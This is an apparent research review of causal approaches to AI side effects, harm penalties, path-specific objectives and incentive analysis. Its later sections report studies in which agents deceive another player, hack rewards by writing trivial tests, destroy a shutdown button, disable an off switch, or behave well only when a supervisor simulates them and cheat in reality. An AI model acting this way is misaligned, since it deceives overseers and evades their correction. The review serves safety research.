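| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Subtracting λ times the harm from the utility makes an agent prefer treatment 1 for any positive λ. The subtracted term is an impact penalty that counts only changes for the worse, so it doesn't discourage the agent from helping people. But it requires the designer to know what counts as worse, and general impact penalties were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

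Penalising harm is different from penalising risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 would become a loss of $2,000. One that also penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, and if the penalty is large enough it cancels the investment, because it treats market fluctuations as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm compares each result with what Alice would have had if it had not acted, and never lowers her expected return.

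Richens and colleagues then prove a result about factual objectives, which depend only on the situation, the action and the outcome that actually occurs. Ordinary reward functions are of this kind. For any factual objective, some change in how actions produce outcomes would make it possible for maximising the objective to lead to a needlessly harmful action, one for which an alternative would be at least as good for the user on average and cause less expected harm. Retraining the agent after the change doesn't help. The theorem assumes that the agent has at least two alternatives to the default, and that every action's best outcome is better than every other action's worst.

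For example, a designer who knows that treatment 2 kills some patients could give a lower reward for deaths that follow it. But if the treatments swapped mechanisms, so that treatment 1 cured 80% of patients and killed 20%, each would still have a survival rate of 80%. The data would not change, and the agent would still choose treatment 1. An objective that includes the harm penalty avoids this mistake if the agent has the correct causal model.

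The theorem proves that such a change exists but does not show that it is likely. It also matters only to someone who already accepts that there can be good reason to prefer one of two treatments with identical survival rates.

Richens and colleagues also applied the measure to a model of the drug aripiprazole, which they took from an analysis of randomised trials. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. The harm figure depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which the trials couldn't test.

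### Objections to counterfactual harm

The statisticians Dawid and Senn (2023) reject the whole approach as "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. They defend standard decision theory, which judges a treatment by the outcomes that actually occur rather than those that might have occurred under another treatment.

*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) shows that when the outcome is death, a policy chosen on counterfactual grounds will in general let more people die. For example, suppose an improved treatment 2 cures 84% of patients and kills 16%. Half of those it kills would otherwise have lived, so the expected harm is 0.08. With harm weighted by λ = 1, treatment 2 scores 0.84 − 0.08 = 0.76, against 0.80 for treatment 1. The agent therefore chooses treatment 1, under which four more patients in every hundred die than under treatment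 2.

I find this a strong objection to a large harm penalty in medicine, where doing nothing is often deadly. It is weaker for a household robot, whose owner may well accept slower work in return for fewer broken vases.

Researchers also disagree about whether counterfactuals are needed to detect harm. Mueller and Pearl had given an example in which only a counterfactual analysis seemed to reveal that a treatment was harmful. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) points out that they had used the non-experimental data only in the counterfactual analysis. It shows that, under Mueller and Pearl's own minimal assumptions, an analysis based on interventions always gives the same answer about harm if it uses the same information. The difference between treatments 1 and 2 remains, but it comes from the mechanisms that Richens and colleagues stipulated, not from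 any outcome data.

*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) identifies which counterfactual penalties one can calculate from data. Assuming overlap and no hidden confounding, the average penalty is identifiable if and only if the penalty is a sum of terms that each involve the outcome of just one action. A treatment's benefit minus its harm has this form, but harm alone does not, because it depends on whether the same patient would survive untreated and die if treated. The average of the case-by-case impact measure is not identifiable either, because that measure also depends jointly on the outcomes of different actions.

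Survival rates do limit the possible harm, which can't exceed the share of patients who would survive untreated or the share who die under treatment. For both of the original treatments, the harm therefore lies between 0 and 0.2. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study the related problem of inferring how much harm an AI believes its decisions cause. Even if the AI correctly predicts the effects of its decisions, its behaviour reveals this belief only approximately.

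A simple comparison with the default also overlooks harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them either way, so by this comparison Alice hasn't harmed him. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a definition of causation that allows some facts to stay as they actually were. If we hold fixed that Eve didn't steal the clubs, Bob would have kept them had Alice not acted, so Alice caused the loss. Richens and colleagues get the same answer by leaving out the path from Alice's action to Eve's. They object that the definition in *Quantifying Harm* sometimes finds harm in harmless actions and is too hard to compute except in small models.

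### Effects that pass through other people

An AI agent's effects often depend on how people respond to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that suggests treatments for sepsis and a clinician who can override them. Suppose the AI suggested treatment C and the patient died, but would have lived if the AI had suggested treatment E. This doesn't show that E is the better treatment, because the clinician might have responded to that suggestion by overriding it and choosing something else.

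The clinician-specific effect, meaning the effect that passes through the clinician, is defined using two hypothetical cases. In the first, the AI suggests E and everyone responds naturally. In the second, the AI takes its actual actions, but the clinician does what they would have done in the first case. The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the second case and what actually happened.

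Data alone can't determine this effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues calculate it by assuming that each variable's possible values have a known order, and that a higher value of its chance factor never moves the variable down that order. In one of their tests, using the wrong order caused substantial errors.

Researchers simulated sepsis treatment and searched the failed runs for single actions by the AI that, if changed, would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even with a clinician who highly trusted the AI, close to 40% of these changes had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone.

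A designer might want to use such a measure to avoid penalising an agent for other people's choices, but responsibility can't always be split between the agent and those people. Suppose the robot moves a vase from a shelf to a table, where a visitor drops it. The same movements by the visitor would have broken nothing if the vase had stayed on the shelf, so the visitor-specific effect is zero. Nothing would have broken either if the robot had moved the vase but the visitor had behaved as if it were still on the shelf, so the effect that bypasses the visitor is also zero. Subtracting the visitor-specific effect from the total would therefore penalise the robot for the whole breakage, while counting only the effect that bypasses the visitor would not penalise it at all.

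## Can an agent be trained to ignore its influence on part of the world?

A penalty for changing people's opinions gives an agent a reason to control those opinions. Designers can instead exclude from the agent's objective anything it would gain by influencing those opinions. The agent may still change what people think, but only as a by-product of pursuing something else.

### Holding one channel fixed

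Taylor (2016) turned an idea of the AI researcher Chris Olah into a formal rule in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Let A be the agent's action, C the outcome, and B the channel whose influence the agent should ignore. For example, C could be the agent's reward and B the program that computes it. An ordinary agent might rewrite that program to increase its reward.

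The agent chooses a probability distribution over actions. If its current distribution is d, the value of switching to d′ is

v(d′; d) = E[U(C)]

where A is drawn from d, A′ from d′, B from P(B | do(A)), and C from P(C | do(A′), do(B)). One action settles the channel, and a separately drawn action settles everything else. The distribution d is optimal if no d′ has a higher value, so the agent does its best while treating the channel as already settled by its own habits.

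Taylor's example is an agent with a shutdown button and four possible actions:

| Action | Does someone press the button? | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | no | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | yes, the agent | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | no | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button and gets 9. Under Taylor's rule, no single action is stable. If the agent always shuts down, the button stays unpressed, so making 10 paperclips looks better. If it always makes paperclips, someone presses the button, so shutting down looks better. The only stable policy is to do each half the time. Both actions are then worth 5, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it.

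So the agent leaves the button alone, but its actual utility is always zero, because someone presses the button exactly when the agent makes paperclips and nobody presses it when the agent shuts down.

Taylor thought the rule resembled utility indifference, the kind of correction that Soares and colleagues tried on their shutdown-button agent. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a family of these methods, which change an agent's rewards so that, for instance, it has no incentive to manipulate the probability of some event. Taylor also expected B to be hard to define precisely in any real application.

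Commenters on the post discussed whether the agent should also ignore information about the channel. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, someone presses the button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button gets pressed, and a staple is worth 2 if it doesn't. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, for an average of 2.5. But the rule draws the state of the button separately from the coin the agent saw, so the agent always gives a press probability 0.5. It therefore values a paperclip at 1.5 and a staple at 1, and makes a paperclip whatever the coin shows.

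One commenter thought this was right, because the coin matters only through the button. Another answered that an AI that sees people preparing to shut it down should take this as a sign that its goal is wrong and limit the damage, without trying to affect whether they go through with it. Taylor's rule can't produce this behaviour because it makes the AI ignore that evidence as well as its own influence.

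### Delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the evidence by using a counterfactual about the case at hand. They divide the state of the world into a robust part S and a delicate part Z. A state is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and an agent could easily do harm by influencing it on purpose. Examples include a person's political beliefs; the market price of an asset, which it may be illegal to influence deliberately; and the code that computes the agent's reward, since an agent that changed the code could also remove any punishment for doing so.

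Their path-specific objective scores an action a by

E[U with action a and Z = Z_ā | what the agent observes]

where Z_ā is the value the delicate state would have taken, with the same chance factors, if the agent had taken a default action ā. The robust state responds to a, but the delicate state does not. In this calculation no causal path runs from the action through Z to the utility, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. The coin stays as it fell, so an agent that treats the button as delicate still makes a paperclip after heads.

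Take again the recommender whose political posts win extra clicks by outraging half of all users. If apolitical posts are the default, the path-specific objective leaves out the clicks that come from outrage, which changes the daily clicks per user as follows:

| Clicks on political posts from calm users | Best posts, ordinary objective | Best posts, path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | political, 7 to 4 | political, 5 to 4 |
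| 3 | political, 5 to 4 | apolitical, 4 to 3 |

The new objective removes the problem in the second row, where outrage was the only thing that made political posts worthwhile. In the first row, the system still outrages half its users, even though it no longer gains anything by doing so.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore need the delicate state to be stable as well, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Similarly, having to type "Delete my repo" protects a programmer from deleting a repository by accident, but not from an attacker.

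To calculate the objective, designers have to supply Z_ā. The most principled way is a policy baseline, where they choose a default policy they trust and simulate how the delicate state would evolve under it from the present moment. If they can't simulate that, they can write down a rule for how the state usually evolves, which is called a state baseline. They can also hold the state at its present or initial value, which is reasonable if it changes little. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the state. For example, forecasting Z from the agent's own policy gives ordinary reinforcement learning again.

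Several older proposals are special cases of this approach. For example, some researchers suggested learning a model of a user's preferences, freezing it, and using the frozen model to reward the agent. This amounts to holding the delicate state at a fixed value.

### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the idea in a small grid world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push the person into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

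The standard agent barges the person off the path and earns 10. The path-specific agent evaluates every action as though the person will stay on the path. Under that assumption, barging achieves nothing, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1.

The researchers then made the agent take a random action 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. Once the person was in the water, the agent took the short path, and its average reward rose to 1.43. Subtracting 11 for each push brings the average to 0.9. An agent that avoided the short path even after an accident would have scored lower on that measure.

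A drawback of this flexibility is that the agent treats the person's position as something its actions don't affect, so it has no more reason to pull the person out of the river than to push them in.

### Recommendations that change tastes

The second experiment used an existing simulation of content recommendation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Neural networks learn to predict what each user will click. Users who get good recommendations visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. This selection favours networks that attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, since it is fine to win loyalty by giving good service.

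They changed only the score used for selection, calculating it as if preferences had evolved by default. They tried all three kinds of baseline, with uniformly random recommendations as the default policy, and ran each version 100 times for 2,000 steps. All three reduced the drift in preferences by a similar amount, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy and the change in loyalty stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. An earlier method, which kept moving the networks to new groups of users, looked better at first but eventually led to more drift than making no change.

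None of the methods stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users always grow fonder of what they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift than a random one, whatever its incentives, because it shows users the same topics more often. The users are not stable in the sense the method requires, so removing the recommender's incentive to change them could prevent only part of the drift.

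### Removing the motive or limiting the change

A recommender with an impact penalty has an incentive to hide comments that might change people's minds. One with a path-specific objective does not, but it also has no incentive to avoid articles that happen to shift opinions a great deal.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) take the penalty approach in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They reward a recommender for engagement under three sets of preferences: those the user has now, those the user started with, and the "natural" preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. A recommender that changes a user's tastes may score higher under the first set but will usually score lower under the other two.

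They tested this on simulated users whose preferences they could observe directly. These are the scores of recommenders trained by reinforcement learning:

| Engagement measured by | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced current engagement by about 30% but kept users much closer to the tastes they would otherwise have had. A company couldn't observe anyone's preferences in this way, so the researchers also trained recommenders on a model of users learned from logs. When these were tested on the original simulated users, the penalised version scored 15.52 in total, almost as good as the 16.05 in the table, while the unpenalised version scored 3.36.

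That result depends on favourable logs. The old recommenders chose what to show using only the recorded history, so there was no hidden confounder. The model still had to predict how people would react to sequences that the old recommenders never showed, and this required knowledge of how users choose between items. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, which may not be true of every real platform.

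In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives for an AI that can change what people want. They count the AI as influencing a person if that person's preferences evolve with different probabilities than if the AI had always done nothing. One objective evaluates each event by the preferences the person would have had without the AI. They list Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's objective as similar to this one.

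This can still reward harmful influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it and would hate the life if he did. He would keep this ambition if left alone, so an assistant that acts on the preferences he would have had without its influence will make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes. The assistant isn't rewarded for changing his mind about being a poet, but it can't make him one without doing so.

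Forbidding any change in how preferences evolve would protect Derek, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy left is to do nothing. They conclude that each of the eight objectives either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

### What designers have to know

Correct interventional probabilities are not enough to compute the path-specific objective. Suppose today's recommendations affect whether a user returns tomorrow. A user who returns will click on more posts, which the objective should count, and will also see more posts that shape their opinions, which it should ignore. If the user returns but would have stayed away under the default, computing the objective requires estimating how they would click with the opinions they would have had if they had stayed away.

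No experiment can put a user in that position. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone don't determine these quantities, except for effects within a single step. The difficulty arises whenever the action affects a variable that influences the reward through both a path that counts and one that doesn't. Outside a simulator, designers have to assume how events under the action relate to events under the default, or settle for bounds on the quantities. An inaccurate estimate of Z_ā will still remove the incentive as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the action, but the agent may then optimise for circumstances that would never have arisen.

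Designers also need a correct causal graph, and it isn't obvious how to divide a real situation into variables. They have to observe at least part of the delicate state, which is hard when it consists of beliefs. What counts as delicate is an ethical question. Nobody knows how to prove that a state is stable, although one bad outcome is enough to show that it isn't. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures. They add that this stability could fail if the content a user finds most interesting also radicalises them.

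### When something else stands in for the delicate state

Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that an agent with no incentive to control part of the world may still behave as if it had one. They criticise a proposal by Carey and colleagues to choose posts by predicting what users would click if their opinions hadn't changed.

In one example, an AI in a mobile game picks a new player's first opponent. A player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon is the key to winning, and buy it. The designers want to stop the AI from exploiting this, so they have it predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had stayed the same.

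Suppose the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy, more expensive sword that is no better. Any opponent with a sword teaches the player the same thing about fighting with swords. With the original ranking put back, the AI predicts that the player will buy the cheaper one, so it gains nothing by showing off the flashy one. Now replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace. An opponent with a mace changes the player's ranking and also teaches the player how to use a mace:

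| Opponent's weapon | Player learns to use | Player's ranking | Player buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | sword | equal | longsword |
| Mace | mace | mace is better | mace |
| Mace | mace | equal | never observed |

The AI needs the third row, but its data contain only the first two, which fit two different assumptions perfectly. If the AI assumes that purchases follow the ranking, it predicts a longsword, and the method works. If it assumes that purchases follow what the player has learned, it predicts a mace and keeps matching players with mace-wielders, as if its objective had not changed.

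This is a failure of overlap, like the dam log that contains no storm with the gate closed. The ranking and the player's knowledge share much of the same information, so the AI can use one as a proxy for the other. A few exceptions might make the problem worse. If the only person who learned about maces without changing their ranking was an artist who bought the mace for its looks, the AI would plan every match around the artist's tastes.

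A better model of players wouldn't always stop the ranking from moving in the direction that makes money. If knowing how to use a mace really does make people buy one, the AI has a legitimate reason to choose opponents with maces, and players will overrate maces as a side effect.

One of the researchers who had proposed the method agreed that removing the incentive doesn't make a variable safe from influence. They had already renamed the concept from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive", to distinguish deliberate control from control as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous, because the agent can learn to act exactly as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

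Another commenter defended the method with an example in which it works. A site suggests five posts one after another, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. Users click a cat post half the time. They click a first panda post only 40% of the time, but those who do become so fond of pandas that they click all the rest. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, compared with 0.97 for five cat posts. If the site ignores the change in taste, its estimate for five panda posts is only 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats. But if every available post changed people's opinions, no method of choosing posts could prevent that change.

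Carey and colleagues suggest collecting better data by showing each user only one post, so that earlier posts don't affect the results. The commenter thought this would work but would leave so little data that the recommendations might get much worse. Designers could also hold more variables at their original values, including what the player has learned. Each added variable blocks another way to manipulate players but also makes the AI worse at its job. If designers held enough variables fixed, the AI might do no better than picking opponents at random.

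Armstrong and Gorman suggest using a counterfactual about a random future event instead, because such an event shares no information with anything the AI can affect now. Armstrong and Levinstein's unstable gas relies on similar randomness. People's opinions, however, are connected to nearly everything else about them.

### Deception and reward hacking

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives in two games where an agent can gain by deceiving another player. In the first game, the agent is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It earns 2 if the other player doesn't attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The other player sees only whether the agent defends or retreats, and wants to attack only if the agent is weak.

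An ordinary agent always defends, so that it never looks weak, and earns 2.9 on average, compared with 2.8 if it were honest. The path-specific agent trains as if its action had no effect on the other player's decision. Its action can then gain it only the reward of 1 for suiting its type, so it learns to be honest.

In the second game, the agent knows a number that the other player has to guess, and it earns only by influencing the guess. It usually earns the most when the guess is right, but one time in ten it would earn more from a particular wrong guess. Under the path-specific objective, every policy scores the same, so the agent learns nothing, not even to report the number truthfully. Cutting the path to the other player's decision removes the incentive to teach or persuade as well as the incentive to deceive.

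A rival method called shielding learned the best honest policy in both games by checking each new policy for deception before adopting it. It needs a safe policy to start from, and it checks every possible situation, which may not be feasible outside such small games.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a related idea to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers don't want. They train the agent to maximise only its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer judges each action without seeing its results. They prove that an agent trained this way has no control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has one on all of them.

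In one test of MONA, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial test cases that its code could easily pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did much better on separate, high-quality tests. If the approval depended on actual outcomes, hacking over several steps could return, just as a path-specific agent regains its incentive if Z_ā depends on its action.

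MONA removes an agent's incentive to set up a later hack, but the agent can still gain now by misleading a human overseer into believing that an action will turn out well. An agent trained with MONA also won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand. For that reason, the researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

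## What does a reinforcement learner estimate when it has no causal model?

Most of the measures so far need a simulator or a causal graph to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. Many trained agents have neither and learn action values from experience. Their designers can compute an attainable-utility penalty by subtracting one of these values from another. The values are averages over past cases, so whether the penalty measures a real effect depends on how those cases arose.

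### From averages to effects

Q-learning is the best-known way to learn action values. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates its value for that action:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

The part in square brackets is the target: the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate α sets how far each new target moves the old value. Once the values have settled,

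Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) | s, a]

This is a conditional expectation. It describes the occasions on which the agent took action a, whatever its reasons for doing so.

The value is also causal if the agent sees the full state and explores at random. Within any given state, no confounder then affects both the action and the outcome, so the average outcome observed after action a equals the average outcome if someone set the action to a. The values inside the target are averages of the same kind, so the same holds at every later step. Q(s, a) is therefore the average return from setting the action to a now and to the best action at each later step.

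Exploration also provides overlap. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that Q-learning converges to the correct values if every combination of state and action occurs infinitely often.

### A change the agent can't see

Suppose a robot can either loosen a shelf's bracket in the evening or do nothing, and the shelf looks the same either way. A loosened shelf falls overnight with probability 0.8, and a sound one never falls. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 if the shelf is standing in the morning, and rewards are not discounted. The robot explores by flipping a coin each evening to choose its action, so the choice has no confounder.

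The true values are 0.2 for loosening the bracket and 1 for the no-op, so the penalty for loosening should be 0.8. But the robot sees a standing shelf after either action, so it learns a single value for that observation. Half the shelves that look like this are loose, so the value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. Both actions therefore get the value 0.6, and the penalty for loosening the bracket is zero.

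The robot would get the right answer from the same data if it averaged the morning outcomes separately for each evening action. Q-learning goes wrong because it treats the present observation as if it contained everything relevant to the future.

### A no-op the agent has hardly tried

In the three-square corridor without draughts, one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step with the vase intact. For this goal, the correct values are 10 for the no-op and for stepping away from the vase, and 0 for stepping onto it. Suppose the agent has learned the values of both moves but has tried the no-op only five times. With a starting value of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate of the no-op's value is 10 × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 4.1.

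The penalty is then 5.9 for stepping away, when it should be 0, and 4.1 for breaking the vase, when it should be 10. If the agent has never tried the no-op, it can break the vase without any penalty. A neural network may do better or worse, because it estimates the value of an untried action from its experience with other actions. Turner and colleagues' model-free agent had less trouble with this because it first explored at random for a long time.

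Occasional random actions don't always help. Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent may select every action and still fail to explore if something overrides its choices. If a safety driver takes the wheel whenever a car's agent selects the no-op, the agent will never observe what happens when nobody steers.

### Learning from someone who knows more

Agents often learn from data that another decision-maker produced. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the simplest case, a single decision with a hidden confounder. An agent's own log is confounded in the same way if its policy used a sensor reading that the value network doesn't receive.

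*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example based on the video game Pong. An expert program sees the whole screen and tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when its opponent is in a corner and can't return it. The learner watches the expert's games with the opponent and the score hidden, so shots to the centre look more effective than they are. Two versions of deep Q-learning, one with a memory, failed to learn an effective policy from these games. A third version, which played the game itself with the opponent and score hidden, also failed, and adding the expert's games made learning worse.

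*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) sets up a similar problem with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The demonstrator sees 11 numbers describing the robot's state, and the learner sees all but the thigh joint's angle. Good demonstrations didn't help the learner, and conservative Q-learning, a standard method for learning from logs, didn't correct for the missing angle.

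The Pong researchers' remedy is to learn a lower bound on each value instead of an average:

lower bound for a = P(a | s) × (average target after a in the log) + P(not a | s) × (worst reward + γ × value of the worst next state)

The formula uses the logged outcome for visits where the demonstrator took action a, and the worst possible outcome for all other visits. At each logged step, the learner updates the values of all the actions, using the usual target for the action the demonstrator took and the pessimistic target for the rest. It consistently outperformed standard deep Q-learning on twelve Atari games with confounded data. The Hopper researchers use a related equation to turn the demonstrations into extra rewards that guide the learner's own practice.

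These methods are designed to find a good policy, but they can make a side-effect penalty worse. An agent that maximises a lower bound on its return will achieve at least that bound. But an attainable-utility penalty is the difference between two values, and subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a bound on that difference.

The log of the draught-sensing controller shows what can go wrong. In that log, the no-op had a value of 2 for the vase goal and accounted for 125 of the 1,000 visits. Suppose the controller stepped away on 800 visits and onto the vase on the other 75. The no-op's lower bound is 0.125 × 2 = 0.25, and the lower bound for stepping away is 0.8 × 10 = 8. For the vase goal alone, the penalties are:

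| Source of the values | Stepping away | Breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|
| True effects | 0 | 9 |
| Averages from the log | 8 | 2 |
| Lower bounds | 7.75 | 0.25 |

The penalty for breaking the vase is now almost zero, because the controller rarely stood still and the bound assumes the worst possible outcome for all the other visits. Adding upper bounds would make the uncertainty clear, but the penalty could then be anything from 0 to 9. Recording the draughts would help more. The controller sometimes stood still both with and without a draught, so the log would then determine the no-op's value. It still wouldn't determine the value of stepping away, because the controller never did that in a draught.

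### When someone else changes the action

The action an agent selects may differ from the one it carries out, for instance because a supervisor overrides it or a motor is damaged. Langlois and Everitt show that learning algorithms respond to this in different ways. Q-learning estimates the value of the actions carried out, as if the agent will be free to choose the best action at every later step. Sarsa uses the value of a single next action instead of the value of the best one. In "virtual" Sarsa this is the action the policy would choose, and in "empirical" Sarsa it is the action that is carried out. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward.

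In one test, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent cheats, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. The researchers also tested the algorithms in two grid worlds, one with an off switch that the agent can disable and the other with a bottle of whisky that gives a small reward but makes many later actions random.

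| Algorithm | Where it does the task | Cheats in simulation? | Cheats in reality? | Typical reward | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | yes | tries to | −3 | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | yes | tries to | −3 | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | yes | would try to | 1 | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | reality | no | yes | 3 | yes | no |

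The evolution strategy received the most reward by behaving well only in simulation. Langlois and Everitt therefore prefer the agents that received the least, because they cheat openly and leave the off switch alone. But those agents also do nothing to avoid damaging themselves.

Q-learning estimates the effect of setting the executed action, while an evolution strategy estimates the effect of setting the policy. The designer of a side-effect penalty must likewise decide whether its baseline is a no-op that the agent selects or one that is executed. A car whose agent selects the no-op arrives safely if the safety driver takes over, but a car that executes the no-op probably crashes. A penalty with the executed no-op as its baseline would therefore leave far more damage unpenalized. Designers can sometimes choose between the two by recording the action before or after the override. The convergence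 proof for Q-learning also assumes that overrides depend only on the policy and the recorded state. A supervisor who steps in after noticing a danger the agent can't see would confound the data, like the expert in Pong.

### Two diagrams of one Q-learner

In a causal influence diagram, an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if a path runs from its decision through that variable to its utility. Carey gives an example, credited to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which this test has two different results for the same machine.

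A Q-learner in state S makes a decision D, which affects the next state S₁ and, through it, the reward R. If we draw the learner as an agent that maximises reward, the path D → S₁ → R allows an instrumental control incentive on S₁. But when the learner acts, it only looks up its learned values and takes the action with the highest one, so we can instead draw it as an agent whose utility is the learned value, E[R | S, D]. The only arrows into this utility come from S and D, so no path from D to the utility passes through S₁, which rules out the incentive. The decision still changes S₁, but in this diagram the change is only a side effect.

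For example, the recommender's political posts get 5 clicks and its apolitical posts get 4, a difference due only to outrage. If we give its users the opinions they would have had after apolitical posts, its utility measured in clicks falls from 5 to 3. Its utility measured by learned value stays at 5, because that value is already stored and doesn't depend on anyone's opinions. But the learned value is 5 only because outrage brought clicks during training. As Carey points out, harmful influence may be just as finely tuned to the agent's objective even when the diagram shows no incentive.

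The test is correct for each diagram, but a designer can make an incentive disappear from the diagram by replacing an outcome with a learned prediction of it. This can also hide an incentive created by a penalty. If the penalty comes from learned attainable-utility values and we draw those values as the utility, the diagram no longer shows a robot's incentive to control a visitor who might drop a vase, but the robot may still lock the visitor out.

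### Finding the decisions by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to determine by experiment which variables are decisions and which are utilities. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

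Their graphs include a variable for the rule behind each ordinary variable, such as the decision rule D̃ in the irrigation example. In one example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is usually on the right. An experimenter changes one rule at a time, such as where the cheese tends to be, and lets the mouse learn about the change. If the mouse's rule for choosing a direction also changes, the experimenter draws an arrow between the two rules.

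The experimenter then cuts variables off from their effects. The mouse's choice is a decision because the mouse's rule for choosing stops responding to the cheese once the choice has no effects. Getting the cheese is a utility because the mouse cares about it even when it has no further effects. The mouse's position is only a means because the mouse stops responding to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

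In the recommender example, the experimenter could stop outrage from increasing clicks and then retrain the system. Political posts would get 3 clicks and apolitical posts 4, so the system would switch to apolitical posts. This would show that its original choice depended on outrage increasing clicks, a dependence the learned-value diagram omits.

Kenton and colleagues apply the method to another system that Christiano had raised as a problem. An "actor" takes the action that a "critic" rates highest, and the critic tries to predict the reward. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent shows no incentive to influence the state. The experiments show that both are agents, because the critic adapts to how actions affect the state and the actor adapts to the critic. Incentive tests for a single agent don't apply to the diagram with two agents, and a version for several agents still has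 to be developed. A simpler diagram that leaves out the critic is also accurate and does show an instrumental control incentive on the state.

They conclude that the graphical test is reliable only if decision rules are the only rules that depend on other rules. Learned values violate this condition, since retraining changes them whenever the world changes. This problem also casts doubt on a recommender that Everitt and colleagues had considered safe, which maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. If designers fit that model to past clicks, its predictions will depend on how posts change people's minds. Everitt and colleagues probably intended a different way of making the predictions, but their diagram doesn't distinguish between the two.

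If the experimenter leaves out a utility variable, the method labels that variable's direct causes as utilities instead. Carey adds that the results depend on which variables one treats as rules. They also depend on whether the system includes its training process. A policy that has stopped learning generally won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, so it isn't an agent by this definition, although the process that trained it is.

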